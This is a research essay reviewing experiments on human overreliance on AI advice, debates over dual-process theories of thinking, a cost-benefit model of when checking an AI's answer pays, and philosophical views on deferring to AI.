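In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Milano-Bicocca, Introzzi found even less difference between the two arrangements. About 40 people in the United Kingdom estimated the asking prices of 60 London homes from photographs and a short description. They priced 20 homes alone and 20 with an estimate from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same screen. For the other 20, they gave their own estimate, saw Gemini's and then gave a final one.

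| | Alone | Gemini's estimate shown at once | Own estimate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | £125,411 | £84,802 | £79,004 |
| Average distance from Gemini's estimate | £128,771 | £39,241 | £44,342 |

Introzzi had expected people who saw Gemini's estimate at once to stay closer to it, and so be more accurate, than people who first wrote down their own. Neither difference was statistically significant. People who wrote down their own figure first still moved most of the way to Gemini's. Copying it would have made them even more accurate, since its average error was £66,250. Timing therefore made little difference to how much people relied on good advice, but the experiment can't show whether it protects them from bad advice.

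Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with designs that delayed the AI's advice, but their participants could see in the photograph what the AI had missed. A second look at two similar faces, or at a kitchen in London, is less likely to show whether the person or the AI is right.

### Does AI advice stop people from saying "I don't know"?

People in these experiments had to give an answer, but in real life they can often admit that they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues allowed this in all five experiments of their film quiz, in which the AI was nearly always wrong. In the first four, people could ask for the AI's answer, while in the last it appeared automatically. These are the shares of questions that people declined to answer:

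| Experiment | People | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The effect is very large and appeared every time, whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it. In Experiment 3, without money at stake, people working alone declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and 40% wrong. With the AI, they declined 2%, got 11% right and 87% wrong. Of the 47-point rise in wrong answers, 30 points came from questions people would otherwise have declined and 17 from questions they would otherwise have got right.

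At 10 cents gained or lost per answer, people with the AI in Experiment 3 would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline questions more often, but that this effect would be smaller when they had the AI. The second part of the prediction failed in all three experiments with money. In Experiment 3, for example, money raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The difference between those increases, 9 and 6 percentage points, could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the AI and the stakes acted largely independently, but that depends on how one measures the effect. In relative terms, money increased the share fourfold with the AI and by just over a quarter without it.

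On the feeling-of-rightness account, a fluent answer makes people feel sure enough to stop thinking. The confidence ratings in Experiment 2 fit this account. Without money at stake, people's average confidence in their answers was 29.6 out of 100 when working alone and 75.9 with the AI. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

If we read the last figure as a 73.5% chance of being right, it is well above the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile, so people with the AI had a sensible reason to answer. Their mistake was believing the AI, which they could have done either without thinking or by reasoning that such tools are usually right.

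Part of the effect may also come from people trying to save effort. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining, along with "I don't know". Someone who wants to finish quickly may leave a box empty when working alone but copy the AI's answer when there is one. Because the AI was almost always wrong, the experiments don't show how often people would decline if it were usually right.

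### Do people judge better when more is at stake?

The MODE model holds that people deliberate when they have both a reason and the opportunity. Higher stakes should therefore help people tell good advice from bad, and a deadline should make it harder. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried both with 302 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave an answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three conditions:

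- **Ordinary:** 50 cents for each right answer.
- **Payment pressure:** the same bonus, but a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- **Time pressure:** the bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds.

Under payment pressure, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Under time pressure, they spent about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although they could have used the full 30, and were slightly less accurate.

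In Haduong and Smith's study, a time limit seems to have made people who saw explanations of the AI's advice worse at telling good advice from bad. Under time pressure, they switched less often from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and when they began with a right answer, they resisted the AI's wrong one less often. This interpretation is uncertain, because in the statistical models pressure had a significant effect on overall accuracy but not on either of these measures of reliance. Haduong and Smith suggest that the time limit made people rely more on the AI, and one participant did report just going with its decision on the timed reviews. But if people had simply relied on the AI more, they would have switched to its right answers more often.

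In Shaw and Nave's study, a 30-second limit on puzzles didn't make people follow wrong advice more often. Time pressure may affect users differently. A 2024 study by Swaroop and colleagues, cited by Haduong and Smith, suggests that slowing down people who overrely on an AI could improve their performance under time pressure.

Introzzi tested stakes with a simpler task. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and estimated the direction in which some of them were moving together. They then saw a simulated adviser's estimate and gave a final one of their own. When stakes were high, a right answer earned €20 and a wrong one cost €10, compared with €1 and 50 cents when stakes were low. The stakes changed from trial to trial in one experiment (44 people) and stayed the same for long blocks of trials in the other (55 people).

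| Experiment | Change | Time taken | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introzzi, stakes mixed | Higher stakes | 3.56 to 4.31 seconds | 50.0% to 49.6% |
| Introzzi, stakes in blocks | Higher stakes | 3.51 to 3.68 seconds | 54.1% to 55.3% |
| Haduong and Smith | Payment pressure | 40% longer before advice, 10% longer after | Little change |
| Haduong and Smith | Time pressure | About 30 to 20 seconds | Slightly lower |

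In both of Introzzi's experiments, higher stakes made people significantly slower but not significantly more accurate. In the experiment that mixed stakes, people were also slightly less confident in their high-stakes answers. A better adviser improved accuracy far more than higher stakes did. In the same experiment, final accuracy was 44.5% with an adviser as accurate as the participant and 55.4% with one that was 20 percentage points more accurate.

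Higher stakes slightly improved how well people used advice in Introzzi's thesis. When Introzzi pools both experiments, a score of how close people came to the ideal way of combining their own estimate with the adviser's rises from about 0.67 to 0.69, a statistically significant difference. Introzzi's conclusion that money has no effect is therefore a little too strong. The stakes were also lower than they looked. Introzzi averaged the winnings over all high-stakes trials and capped total pay at €25, so getting one of those trials right instead of wrong added at most about 50 cents.

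More time therefore doesn't necessarily improve judgement. People may spend the extra seconds worrying about the money, and deliberation helps only if they have useful information to consider. The dots in Introzzi's study had vanished by the time people saw the advice, and people can spot fake hotel reviews only about 55% of the time, so thinking longer was unlikely to help much in either task.

Money reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, where people could trace the route themselves, and in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, when it was paired with feedback. In the film quiz, money improved accuracy among people with the AI, who could also draw on what they remembered. These experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that higher stakes help mainly when people have some way to find the AI's mistakes.

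### Does checking wear off with practice?

Accepting an AI's answers might become a Type 1 process with practice, as reading does. A new user might check each answer, find most of them right, check less and eventually accept them without deciding to. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that students who repeatedly hand work to an AI form a new System 1 habit of giving it a problem as soon as they see one.

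They surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated how much they trusted and used generative AI, and how far they reflected, sought to understand and thought critically in their coursework. The researchers then estimated how many standard deviations each rating changed when another rose by one:

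| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| More trust, AI use | +0.64 |
| More AI use, reflection | −0.66 |
| More AI use, critical thinking | −0.41 |
| More AI use, need for understanding | −0.21 |

The link with reflection is strong, but the link with need for understanding is less certain because the paper reports a negative estimate with an entirely positive 95% range, 0.09 to 0.34. A minus sign may be missing. The pattern was similar for students across academic levels and amounts of AI experience.

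Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers used AI more. The statistical model links this greater use to less reflection and critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues worry about a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who hand over their thinking to AI become less able to think for themselves and then need AI more.

The survey questioned each student only once, so it can't show whether the AI use or the lack of reflection came first. Students who dislike reflection may turn to AI more often. That would fit one of the Wharton experiments, in which people who enjoy thinking consulted the assistant less. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that the associations they found don't establish causes. The questions about thinking also concerned coursework in general, so a low score doesn't show that a student accepts AI answers without checking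 them.

A 2025 Microsoft survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues has similar limits. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) says that workers who used generative AI frequently reported less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". Choudhuri and colleagues instead emphasize the survey's finding that workers with more confidence in the AI did less critical thinking. Neither result shows that the workers had once checked more. Overseeing could include a lot of checking, and one would expect any useful tool to reduce effort.

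Records of what students did avoid the problem of self-report. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* draws on 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, between 2015 and 2025. The researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to handle a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by

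- 31.3% among high school students
- 26.9% among college students
- 9.0% among middle school students.

Fifth-grade pupils, who are about ten years old, showed no detectable change.

The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, but the evidence that AI caused the change is fairly strong. On a separate placement test for college students, time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when the test was unsupervised, but did not fall when it was supervised. If students had become faster at word problems, they should have been faster under supervision too.

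Students also seem to have learned less. On supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 70% chance of answering correctly to about 64%. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, with a 95% range from a 2% to a 44% fall. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 students practised mathematics. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it.

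The paper describes the change in study time as a sign of cognitive surrender across the population, but the data don't show how students came to use AI. A student who pastes in a homework problem to finish sooner may be making a deliberate choice. The effect could also have grown because more students started using AI, rather than because each student checked it less. The researchers compared averages for each topic and quarter, so they can't separate these possibilities. Students took as long as before on supervised tests, which suggests that they were still willing to work through a problem when they had to.

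None of these studies shows that repeated use turns checking into automatic acceptance. The surveys measured what people said about their thinking at one moment, the ALEKS records measured time and test results, and Bastani and colleagues' experiment measured learning. But in Introzzi's house-price experiment, people who used AI more often were less likely to belong to the group that stayed closest to Gemini's estimates. Their odds of being in that group were about 80% lower with each step up a four-point scale of use. This result comes from about 40 people and could be due to chance, but frequent users may also learn where an AI goes wrong.

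If researchers found that people check an AI's answers less over time, the cause could be learning rather than habit. Someone who has checked 50 answers and found them all right has good reason to check fewer. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could follow the same people for several weeks, plant occasional errors in the AI's answers, and then announce that the AI had become less reliable. People who had learned to trust it for good reasons should start checking again, while people whose acceptance had become automatic should often keep accepting answers without checking, even though they had understood the warning.

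## Do the results show two kinds of thinking?

Researchers who design experiments to separate automatic acceptance from well-founded trust assume that habit and reflection are different kinds of thinking. Some psychologists doubt this, arguing that the features supposed to distinguish the two types often don't occur together, or that a single process could produce the same behaviour. The dispute affects research on AI because in most of the experiments, researchers recorded what people decided and inferred how they had thought.

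### Do the features go together?

In 2009 the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul questioned whether the features usually attached to the two types of thinking, such as speed and effort, are perfectly correlated, as two distinct systems would seem to require. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer quantified the objection in 2011. Six features with two values each can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two of those combinations would occur if the features always went together.

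In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued against dual-process theory using its standard example, the bat-and-ball problem. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes their discussion. People can't help thinking of 10 cents, and no experimenter has found a way to make another price come to mind first. But 10 cents comes to mind only if they intend to solve the problem. The response is therefore uncontrollable, like a Type 1 process, and intentional, like a Type 2 process.

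Evans and Stanovich agree that the features often don't occur together, but reply that no theorist predicted they always would. They say the theory needs only one property that separates the two types, such as dependence on working memory. In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) gave a similar answer to Melnikoff and Bargh, objecting that present-day theorists have explicitly refuted the view Melnikoff and Bargh attack.

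This deals with the 64 combinations, but the bat-and-ball example is still hard to fit to the theory. Evans and Stanovich also say that a Type 1 process runs whenever its trigger appears, yet people give the 10-cent answer only if they have a goal as well as the trigger, though Evans and Stanovich could count the goal as part of the trigger.

Critics also point out that mental effort comes in degrees, which looks more like a scale than two types. Evans and Stanovich place this scale inside Type 2 processing, which a person can do carefully or casually. On their view, the need for cognition questionnaire measures where people tend to fall on the scale. So even a strong link between need for cognition and checking an AI's answers would show only that some people deliberate harder than others, which doesn't establish a second kind of thinking.

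### Could a single process follow different rules?

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both come from applying rules, so one kind of process is enough. They use belief bias as an example. In the 1983 experiments, people accepted arguments as valid at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
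| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer interpret this as a conflict between two rules. Evans and Stanovich concede that such figures show two influences on people's answers, and that both could work through one process. But they think the argument about rules is irrelevant, because any process that a computer can imitate follows rules in some sense. Intuition and deliberation could therefore both follow rules and still be different mechanisms.

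Evans and Stanovich base their own case largely on the finding that time pressure and memory load make people less logical and more swayed by belief. If these only made the task harder, people should guess more, and guessing would weaken the influence of both logic and belief. In a 2010 experiment, people of higher cognitive ability resisted belief bias better than others only when the experimenters told them to reason logically. Brain scans show activity in different regions when people answer by logic than when they answer by belief. People who get such problems right can usually explain how, but Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who has given belief bias as the reason for a wrong answer.

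A single-process theorist can answer that people fall back on easier rules when they can't manage harder ones. Evans and Stanovich anticipate this reply and find it implausible, given how many kinds of evidence fit their view. But easy and hard rules might also produce most of these results, including the brain scans, since different rules could use different brain regions. De Neys (2023) defends the dual-process framework in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* but agrees with its critics that no evidence favours a difference in kind over a difference in degree.

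### Right answers that come first

De Neys mainly disputes the assumption that only deliberation can produce the right answer when a wrong answer is tempting. Suppose a player wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray offers a 10% chance and the large one 9%, but many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. On the usual account, those who choose the small tray are first drawn to the large one and then correct themselves.

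Two-response experiments, which Thompson and colleagues used to study the feeling of rightness, can test this. In 2017 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys made the method stricter by having participants give their first answer before a deadline while holding something in memory, which left little time or attention for deliberation. Participants then answered again with no time limit. Those who got the second answer right had typically got the first one right too. Later experiments found the same with the bat-and-ball problem. Some people corrected a wrong first answer by deliberating, but De Neys calls this the exception.

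Experiments that collect only one answer support the same conclusion. In one of the largest, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that restricting deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52% across a wide range of these problems.

De Neys admits that nobody can be sure people didn't deliberate before their first answer, because theorists have never specified how short a deadline or how heavy a memory load would rule it out. But shortening the deadline and increasing the load typically made no difference, which is hard to explain if hidden deliberation produced the right answers.

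De Neys thinks correct intuitions come from practice, just as an adult knows the answer to 3 × 10 after working it out by adding tens as a child. There is still little direct evidence that this happens with reasoning problems. Bago and De Neys found that people who got a problem right at first often struggled to say why, but could usually explain it after they had time to think. Deliberation may therefore help people explain right answers more than it helps them find those answers.

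### Competing intuitions and a threshold

Like Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, De Neys thinks that a conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation. De Neys's model adds a measure of the conflict. Let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be the strengths of two competing intuitions, each from 0 to 1. The person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

and deliberation starts when *U* reaches a threshold. Take Dana again, who reads a chatbot's wrong answer that the dose is two tablets and may remember that it is one. With made-up strengths and a threshold of 0.7, the model gives these results:

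| Strength of "two" | Strength of "one" | *U* | What Dana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Accepts "two" without deliberating |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Deliberates |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Rejects "two" without deliberating |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Deliberates |

Deliberation changes the strengths and stops when *U* falls below the threshold, whether the reason for the change is good or bad. In the second row, Dana might read the leaflet, which would leave "two" with almost no strength. Or Dana might decide that the new tablets must be weaker than last year's. If that lowered the strength of "one" from 0.8 to 0.5, *U* would fall to 0.6, and Dana would stop thinking and take two tablets.

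The formula is only a first sketch. It gives the same uncertainty for two weak intuitions as for two strong ones, though people may not bother to resolve a conflict between weak ones. De Neys suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for two intuitions of strength 0.1 and 0.81 for two of 0.9. But if only one intuition comes to mind, the other's strength is zero, which makes the product zero. Dana would then never question a chatbot's answer, however doubtful it seemed, unless a rival answer came to mind.

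### Objections to De Neys's model

In one of the 34 commentaries published with De Neys's article, Simon Handley, Omid Ghasemi and Michal Bialek doubt that "logical intuitions" have much to do with logic. In many experiments, the premises and conclusions matched superficially in the valid arguments but not in the invalid ones. When Ghasemi and colleagues used invalid arguments with the same kind of match, people's apparent sensitivity to logic was just as strong. De Neys replies that practice should have connected people's intuitions at least partly to the real principle, but agrees that this needs testing. Similarly, a chatbot user's sense that an answer is wrong could depend on clumsy wording, in which case the user would miss errors in polished prose.

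Maryna Kołeczek and Maciej Sekerdej ask how intuition could solve a familiar puzzle when the numbers are new and nobody could have memorized the answer. They suggest that the intuition competing with "10 cents" may be just a suspicion that 10 cents is wrong.

Their suggestion would also help with an example from Ian Newman and Valerie Thompson. Most people are sure that Edinburgh isn't the capital of Botswana, even if they can't name the capital (Gaborone). De Neys would treat this as a weak intuition, which produces high uncertainty and then deliberation. That may well describe someone who needs to know the capital, but someone only judging a chatbot's answer can reject Edinburgh at once. The model can allow for this if "that's wrong" counts as a separate intuition.

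Roman Feiman objects to experiments that use problems with a built-in conflict, because they show how one process interferes with another but reveal little about how either works alone. He compares this to studying how people walk by shackling a weight to their ankles. The Wharton experiments used puzzles of this kind, so they may not show how people judge an AI's answer to a question that has no tempting wrong answer.

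Melnikoff and Bargh would drop the two types of thinking. They point to a 2018 model by Falk Lieder and colleagues in which people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in each kind of situation. A chatbot user might learn this way to check tax advice but not recipes.

Gustav Tinghög and colleagues argue that dual-process theory is a useful general framework partly because it is "practically impossible to falsify". If it can't be falsified, the AI experiments can't confirm it, since no result would have counted against it. The experiments can still test particular versions of the theory, such as the claim that people reach right answers only by correcting wrong ones.

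### What did the AI experiments measure?

If right answers can be intuitive, a user may reject an AI's mistake without stopping to think. In the Wharton experiments, some people who rejected the assistant's wrong answers may have thought of the right one immediately and never felt tempted by the assistant's. Spending a long time on an answer is also ambiguous, because people may use that time to justify a first impression.

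The AI studies have used six main measures, and none of them identifies a type of thinking by itself:

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right and wrong answers | How well people tell them apart | Whether they do so by intuition or deliberation |
| Response time | How long a decision took | Whether people spent the time checking, justifying, hesitating or just reading |
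| Opened explanations | That people wanted to see more | Whether they read it or tested it |
| Eye movements | Where people looked, and for how long | What they made of it |
| Thinking aloud | The steps that people put into words | Intuitions, and whether people would have taken the same steps in silence |
| Reported effort | How hard the task felt | Whether the effort went into judging the AI's answer |

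Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its need for working memory, so a more direct test is to occupy people's working memory. If catching an AI's errors requires Type 2 processing, people should catch fewer of them while trying to remember a string of digits. Most of the AI experiments instead varied the explanations, the payment or the deadline. A deadline is a poor substitute for a memory load because it also reduces the time people have to read the AI's answer and type their own.

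Combining measures would also help. In another of the commentaries, Edward Stupple and Linden Ball recommend looking at people's answers together with their response times, confidence and individual differences. If a user looks from a figure in a chatbot's answer to the corresponding figure in a source and then corrects the chatbot's figure, the look and the correction together are good evidence of checking, though neither proves much alone. They still wouldn't show whether the comparison placed much demand on working memory.

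### Comparing confidence in oneself and in the AI

People might decide whether to accept an AI's answer by judging whether it is more likely to be right than their own. Someone who is 60% sure of their own answer and 75% sure of the AI's would accept the AI's. On this account, the decision doesn't depend on whether anything triggers a second kind of thinking.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured both kinds of confidence. In their first study, 200 people in the United States planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in generative AI from 1 to 7. They could then ask for advice, which the researchers had obtained from ChatGPT and edited to remove a key step. The researchers offered a $10 bonus for the most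 complete plan for each event.

People were more likely to ask for advice when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves, as the account predicts. Afterwards, those who had asked were more confident in the AI, while those who had declined were more confident in themselves. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves, so the advice itself seems to have caused the change.

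People who chose to get advice, or relied on it, wrote more detailed plans but missed key information. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that these people failed to check the advice thoroughly. That is a reasonable guess, but someone could read every step carefully and still not think of the missing one. The researchers measured reliance by how closely a plan resembled the AI's text, so a person who weighed each suggestion and agreed with it would look much like a person who copied it.

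This is fairly good evidence that confidence matters, and it fits the Wharton experiments, in which trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following wrong advice. But neither study varied people's confidence beforehand, so we can't conclude that confidence caused the requests. Rating both kinds of confidence just before each task may also have prompted a comparison that people wouldn't normally make.

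The idea that people compare confidence is also compatible with dual-process theory, because they could make the comparison by intuition or by careful thought. It is an alternative only to the narrower claim that people accept an AI's wrong answers because they fail to deliberate.

### Gathering evidence until there is enough

In *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023) see little need for a separate deliberative process. In the models they favour, a person gathers evidence about the options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. A believable conclusion starts closer to the threshold, so people need less new evidence to accept it. Under time pressure, people can lower the threshold and decide on less evidence.

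An invented example shows how much a single process can explain. Suppose a user judges a chatbot's answer by collecting clues, such as whether a figure looks plausible. Each clue adds or subtracts one point, and 60% of clues point the right way. The user trusts the chatbot enough to start at +1, accepts the answer at +*a* and rejects it at −*a*. Let *r* be the chance that a clue counts against the answer divided by the chance that it counts in favour. This is 0.4/0.6 for right answers and 0.6/0.4 for wrong ones. The chance of accepting the answer is then

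(1 − *r*^(*a* + 1)) / (1 − *r*^(2*a*))

A patient user might set *a* at 4 and a hurried one at 2:

| | Patient user | Hurried user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27% | 58% |

The hurried user accepts about twice as many wrong answers as the patient user. Both do exactly the same thing, but the hurried user stops sooner, so the difference doesn't show that the patient user engages in a separate, deliberative kind of thinking.

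Slow decisions don't require a second process either. If an answer is right and 80% of the clues point that way, the patient user needs about 5 clues on average to decide. If the clues are evenly split, the user needs 15. The decision takes three times as long only because the evidence is less clear.

Hayes and colleagues point out that researchers have specified and tested such models in far more detail than De Neys's, although mostly on simple perceptual decisions. The models' flexibility is also a drawback, because a researcher who can adjust the starting point, the threshold and the quality of the clues can fit many results after the fact. The example predicts that hurried people will follow more wrong advice, but in the Wharton experiments a 30-second limit did not have that effect on people who consulted the assistant. Dual-process theory has the same difficulty.

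### An experiment to separate the accounts

A two-response experiment with AI advice could test these accounts against each other. Participants would see puzzles with an AI's answer already on the screen, and that answer would be wrong half the time. They would type a first answer while remembering a pattern of dots, with just enough time to read the screen. Then they would see the same screen again and answer without a time limit. For a random half of the puzzles, they would remember another pattern while working on the second answer.

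Suppose 30 out of 100 people end up rejecting a wrong answer and giving the right one. If deliberation corrects intuition, perhaps 5 of them were right at first and 25 changed their minds. If most of them reached the right answer by intuition, the split might be 20 and 10. An experiment that recorded only final answers would show 30% correct in both cases.

The accounts make different predictions, provided that the memory load slows down the gathering of evidence without making the clues less reliable:

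| Account | First answer | Second answer, no load | Second answer, with load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation corrects intuition | Most people follow the AI, right or wrong | Many more reject its wrong answers | Few change their minds |
| Competing intuitions (De Neys) | Most of those who will reject a wrong answer already do | A few more reject wrong answers, and people give better reasons | Early rejections last, but people struggle to justify them |
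| Confidence comparison | People follow the AI if they trust it more than themselves | Little change | People follow the AI more, right or wrong, if the load makes them doubt themselves |
| Evidence threshold | People tell right from wrong answers to some extent | They tell them apart better | They do as well as without a load, but take longer |

The second answer under load would help show whether people use one process or two. If people eventually catch as many errors with a load as without one, the load has only slowed them down, as the evidence account predicts. If many still follow the AI's wrong answers however long they take, catching those errors seems to depend on working memory.

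Even so, the result wouldn't be decisive. A load may leave enough working memory for slow deliberation, which would look like slower evidence gathering, and it may also make the clues less reliable, which would look like blocked deliberation. Testing several levels of load would help show which explanation fits.

The experiment would need some controls. Giving a first answer might commit people to it, so one group should answer only once, without a deadline or cognitive load. Only some participants should rate their confidence beforehand, in case rating it changes what they do.

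Several AI experiments, including those on face matching and hotel reviews, already ask people for two answers, but the first comes before they see the AI's answer and shows what they think without it. In this design, people give both answers after seeing the AI's, so the first would capture their immediate reaction to it.

If the results show that most people who catch an AI's errors do so immediately, training people to recognize those errors may help more than making everyone pause. De Neys suggests something similar for reasoning in general, and cites promising early studies in which training improved people's first answers.

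## When is it reasonable to accept an AI's answer without checking?

Psychologists can study whether someone accepted an AI's answer by intuition or after deliberation, but that doesn't settle whether the person was right to accept it. A cook who asks a chatbot how much a cup of flour weighs, and uses the answer without thinking about it, is probably acting sensibly, because the figure is unlikely to be wrong and a dense cake does little harm. An accountant who spends an hour carefully verifying a small sum wastes that hour if the total is then rounded to the nearest million. The cook made the better decision, even though accepting the figure without thinking looks like cognitive surrender.

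### How much is a check worth?

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits gives a simple rule, though none of the studies or philosophers discussed here proposes it. Let

- *q* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong
- *d* be the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer
- *f* be the chance that a check makes the user reject a right answer
- *L* be the loss from ending up with a wrong answer
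- *c* be the cost of the check, in the same units as *L*.

A user who checks still suffers from the errors that the check misses, adds a few by rejecting right answers, and pays for the check. The average losses are

without a check: *qL*
with a check: *q*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*fL* + *c*

Checking pays when the second is smaller, which simplifies to

*L*[*qd* − (1 − *q*)*f*] > *c*

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI which customs code to put on a shipment, and a wrong code costs $1,000. The shopkeeper's checks correct half of the AI's errors (*d* = 0.5) and spoil one right answer in 50 (*f* = 0.02). The most worth spending on a check is then

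*q* = 0.05: 1,000 × (0.025 − 0.019) = $6
*q* = 0.25: 1,000 × (0.125 − 0.015) = $110

The AI is wrong five times as often in the second case, but a check is worth about 18 times as much. When errors are rare, the shopkeeper has many right answers to spoil, and the harm from spoiling some of them nearly cancels the benefit of correcting errors. If the AI were wrong less than about 3.8% of the time, this check would do more harm than good even if it took no time or money. The earlier estimate for the meal task has the same form, since forcing people to think helped only if the AI was wrong more than 21% of the time.

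A rare error can still justify a check if the loss is large, because the rule multiplies the two. But the check has to be a good one. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and the shopkeeper can either reread its answer or look the code up in an official register, which corrects 95% of errors and spoils one right answer in 1,000:

| Value of the check | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
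| Rereading the answer | −$15 | −$1,480 |
| Looking it up | $9 | $851 |

Higher stakes make a good check more valuable and a poor one more harmful. Dana, the chatbot user with the headache, can do a very good check in a minute by reading the medicine leaflet in the kitchen drawer. If the leaflet is always right and avoiding an overdose is worth $100,000, then reading it is worth $100 even if the chance that the chatbot has the dose wrong is only one in a thousand.

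The rule assumes that rejecting a right answer is as serious as accepting a wrong one. Often it is much less serious, for instance if a doubtful user just phones a pharmacist. Checking is then worthwhile more often than the rule implies.

### Should a reliable AI's judgement replace one's own?

Some philosophers think people shouldn't second-guess a reliable authority at all. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this view to AI systems that are better placed than the user to know the truth in some field. The resulting view, which Lange calls AI Preemptionism, holds that the system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons, not be added to them. It is adapted from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of human authorities.

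The main argument for accepting an AI's answer without checking is based on track records. Suppose there are only two possible doses, equally likely beforehand. The chatbot is right about doses 95% of the time, Dana's memory is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 such questions they would disagree on 320, with the chatbot right on 285 of those and Dana on 35. Dana would be right 95% of the time by always accepting the chatbot's answer, but only about 89% of the time by going with memory in a random quarter of the disagreements.

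Lange discusses three objections and thinks AI makes each of them stronger:

- **Missing reasons.** An authority can overlook something that the user knows. People impressed by an AI's record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- **Entrenchment.** Deference can trap people in a community with bad authorities. AI systems can also shape what users see, and they lack the hesitation and self-doubt that might give away an unreliable person.
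- **Lost foundations.** Users who set aside their own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan it depended on.

The second objection is a little overstated for today's chatbots, whose answers can be worded to show doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that people are better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when the wording reflects the model's uncertainty.

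Lange prefers to treat the AI's verdict as one strong reason among others. In Dana's case, this usually leads to the same place. The chatbot's record gives odds of 19 to 1 that the dose is two tablets, and Dana's memory gives odds of 7 to 3 that it is one. Together they give

19 × 3/7 ≈ 8 to 1

in favour of two, so Dana should still follow the chatbot. But if Dana reads "one tablet" in a leaflet that is right 999 times in 1,000, the combined odds become about 123 to 1 against the chatbot. A defender of replacement could call the leaflet a higher authority. That seems fair, but someone who has already set their own reasons aside has little cause to open the drawer.

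Lange's users defer by default and hold back in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making mistakes.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

These conditions are sensible, but someone has to notice when they hold, and a user who defers by default may not be looking. This is the old puzzle of what starts deliberation. Lange also thinks few current systems warrant this default. Medical imaging programs that doctors have tested thoroughly come close. General chatbots are a harder case because they answer questions in fields where nobody has tested them.

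### Telling good authorities from bad

The philosopher Neil Levy defends deference more broadly in *Bad Beliefs* (2022). He argues that people who believe what their community's recognised experts tell them are generally rational, even when the experts are wrong. Testimony from an apparent expert is strong evidence, and a layperson who tries to assess vaccine or climate science alone will usually do worse.

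Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree that people get most of their knowledge from others, but worry that Levy's view can't separate good authorities from bad ones. A novice can easily recognise markers of expertise, such as a professor's title, but can't easily judge whether the professor reasons well. If the markers are enough to justify belief, a member of a doomsday cult is rational to believe a clever, charismatic leader whom teachers and lawyers also follow.

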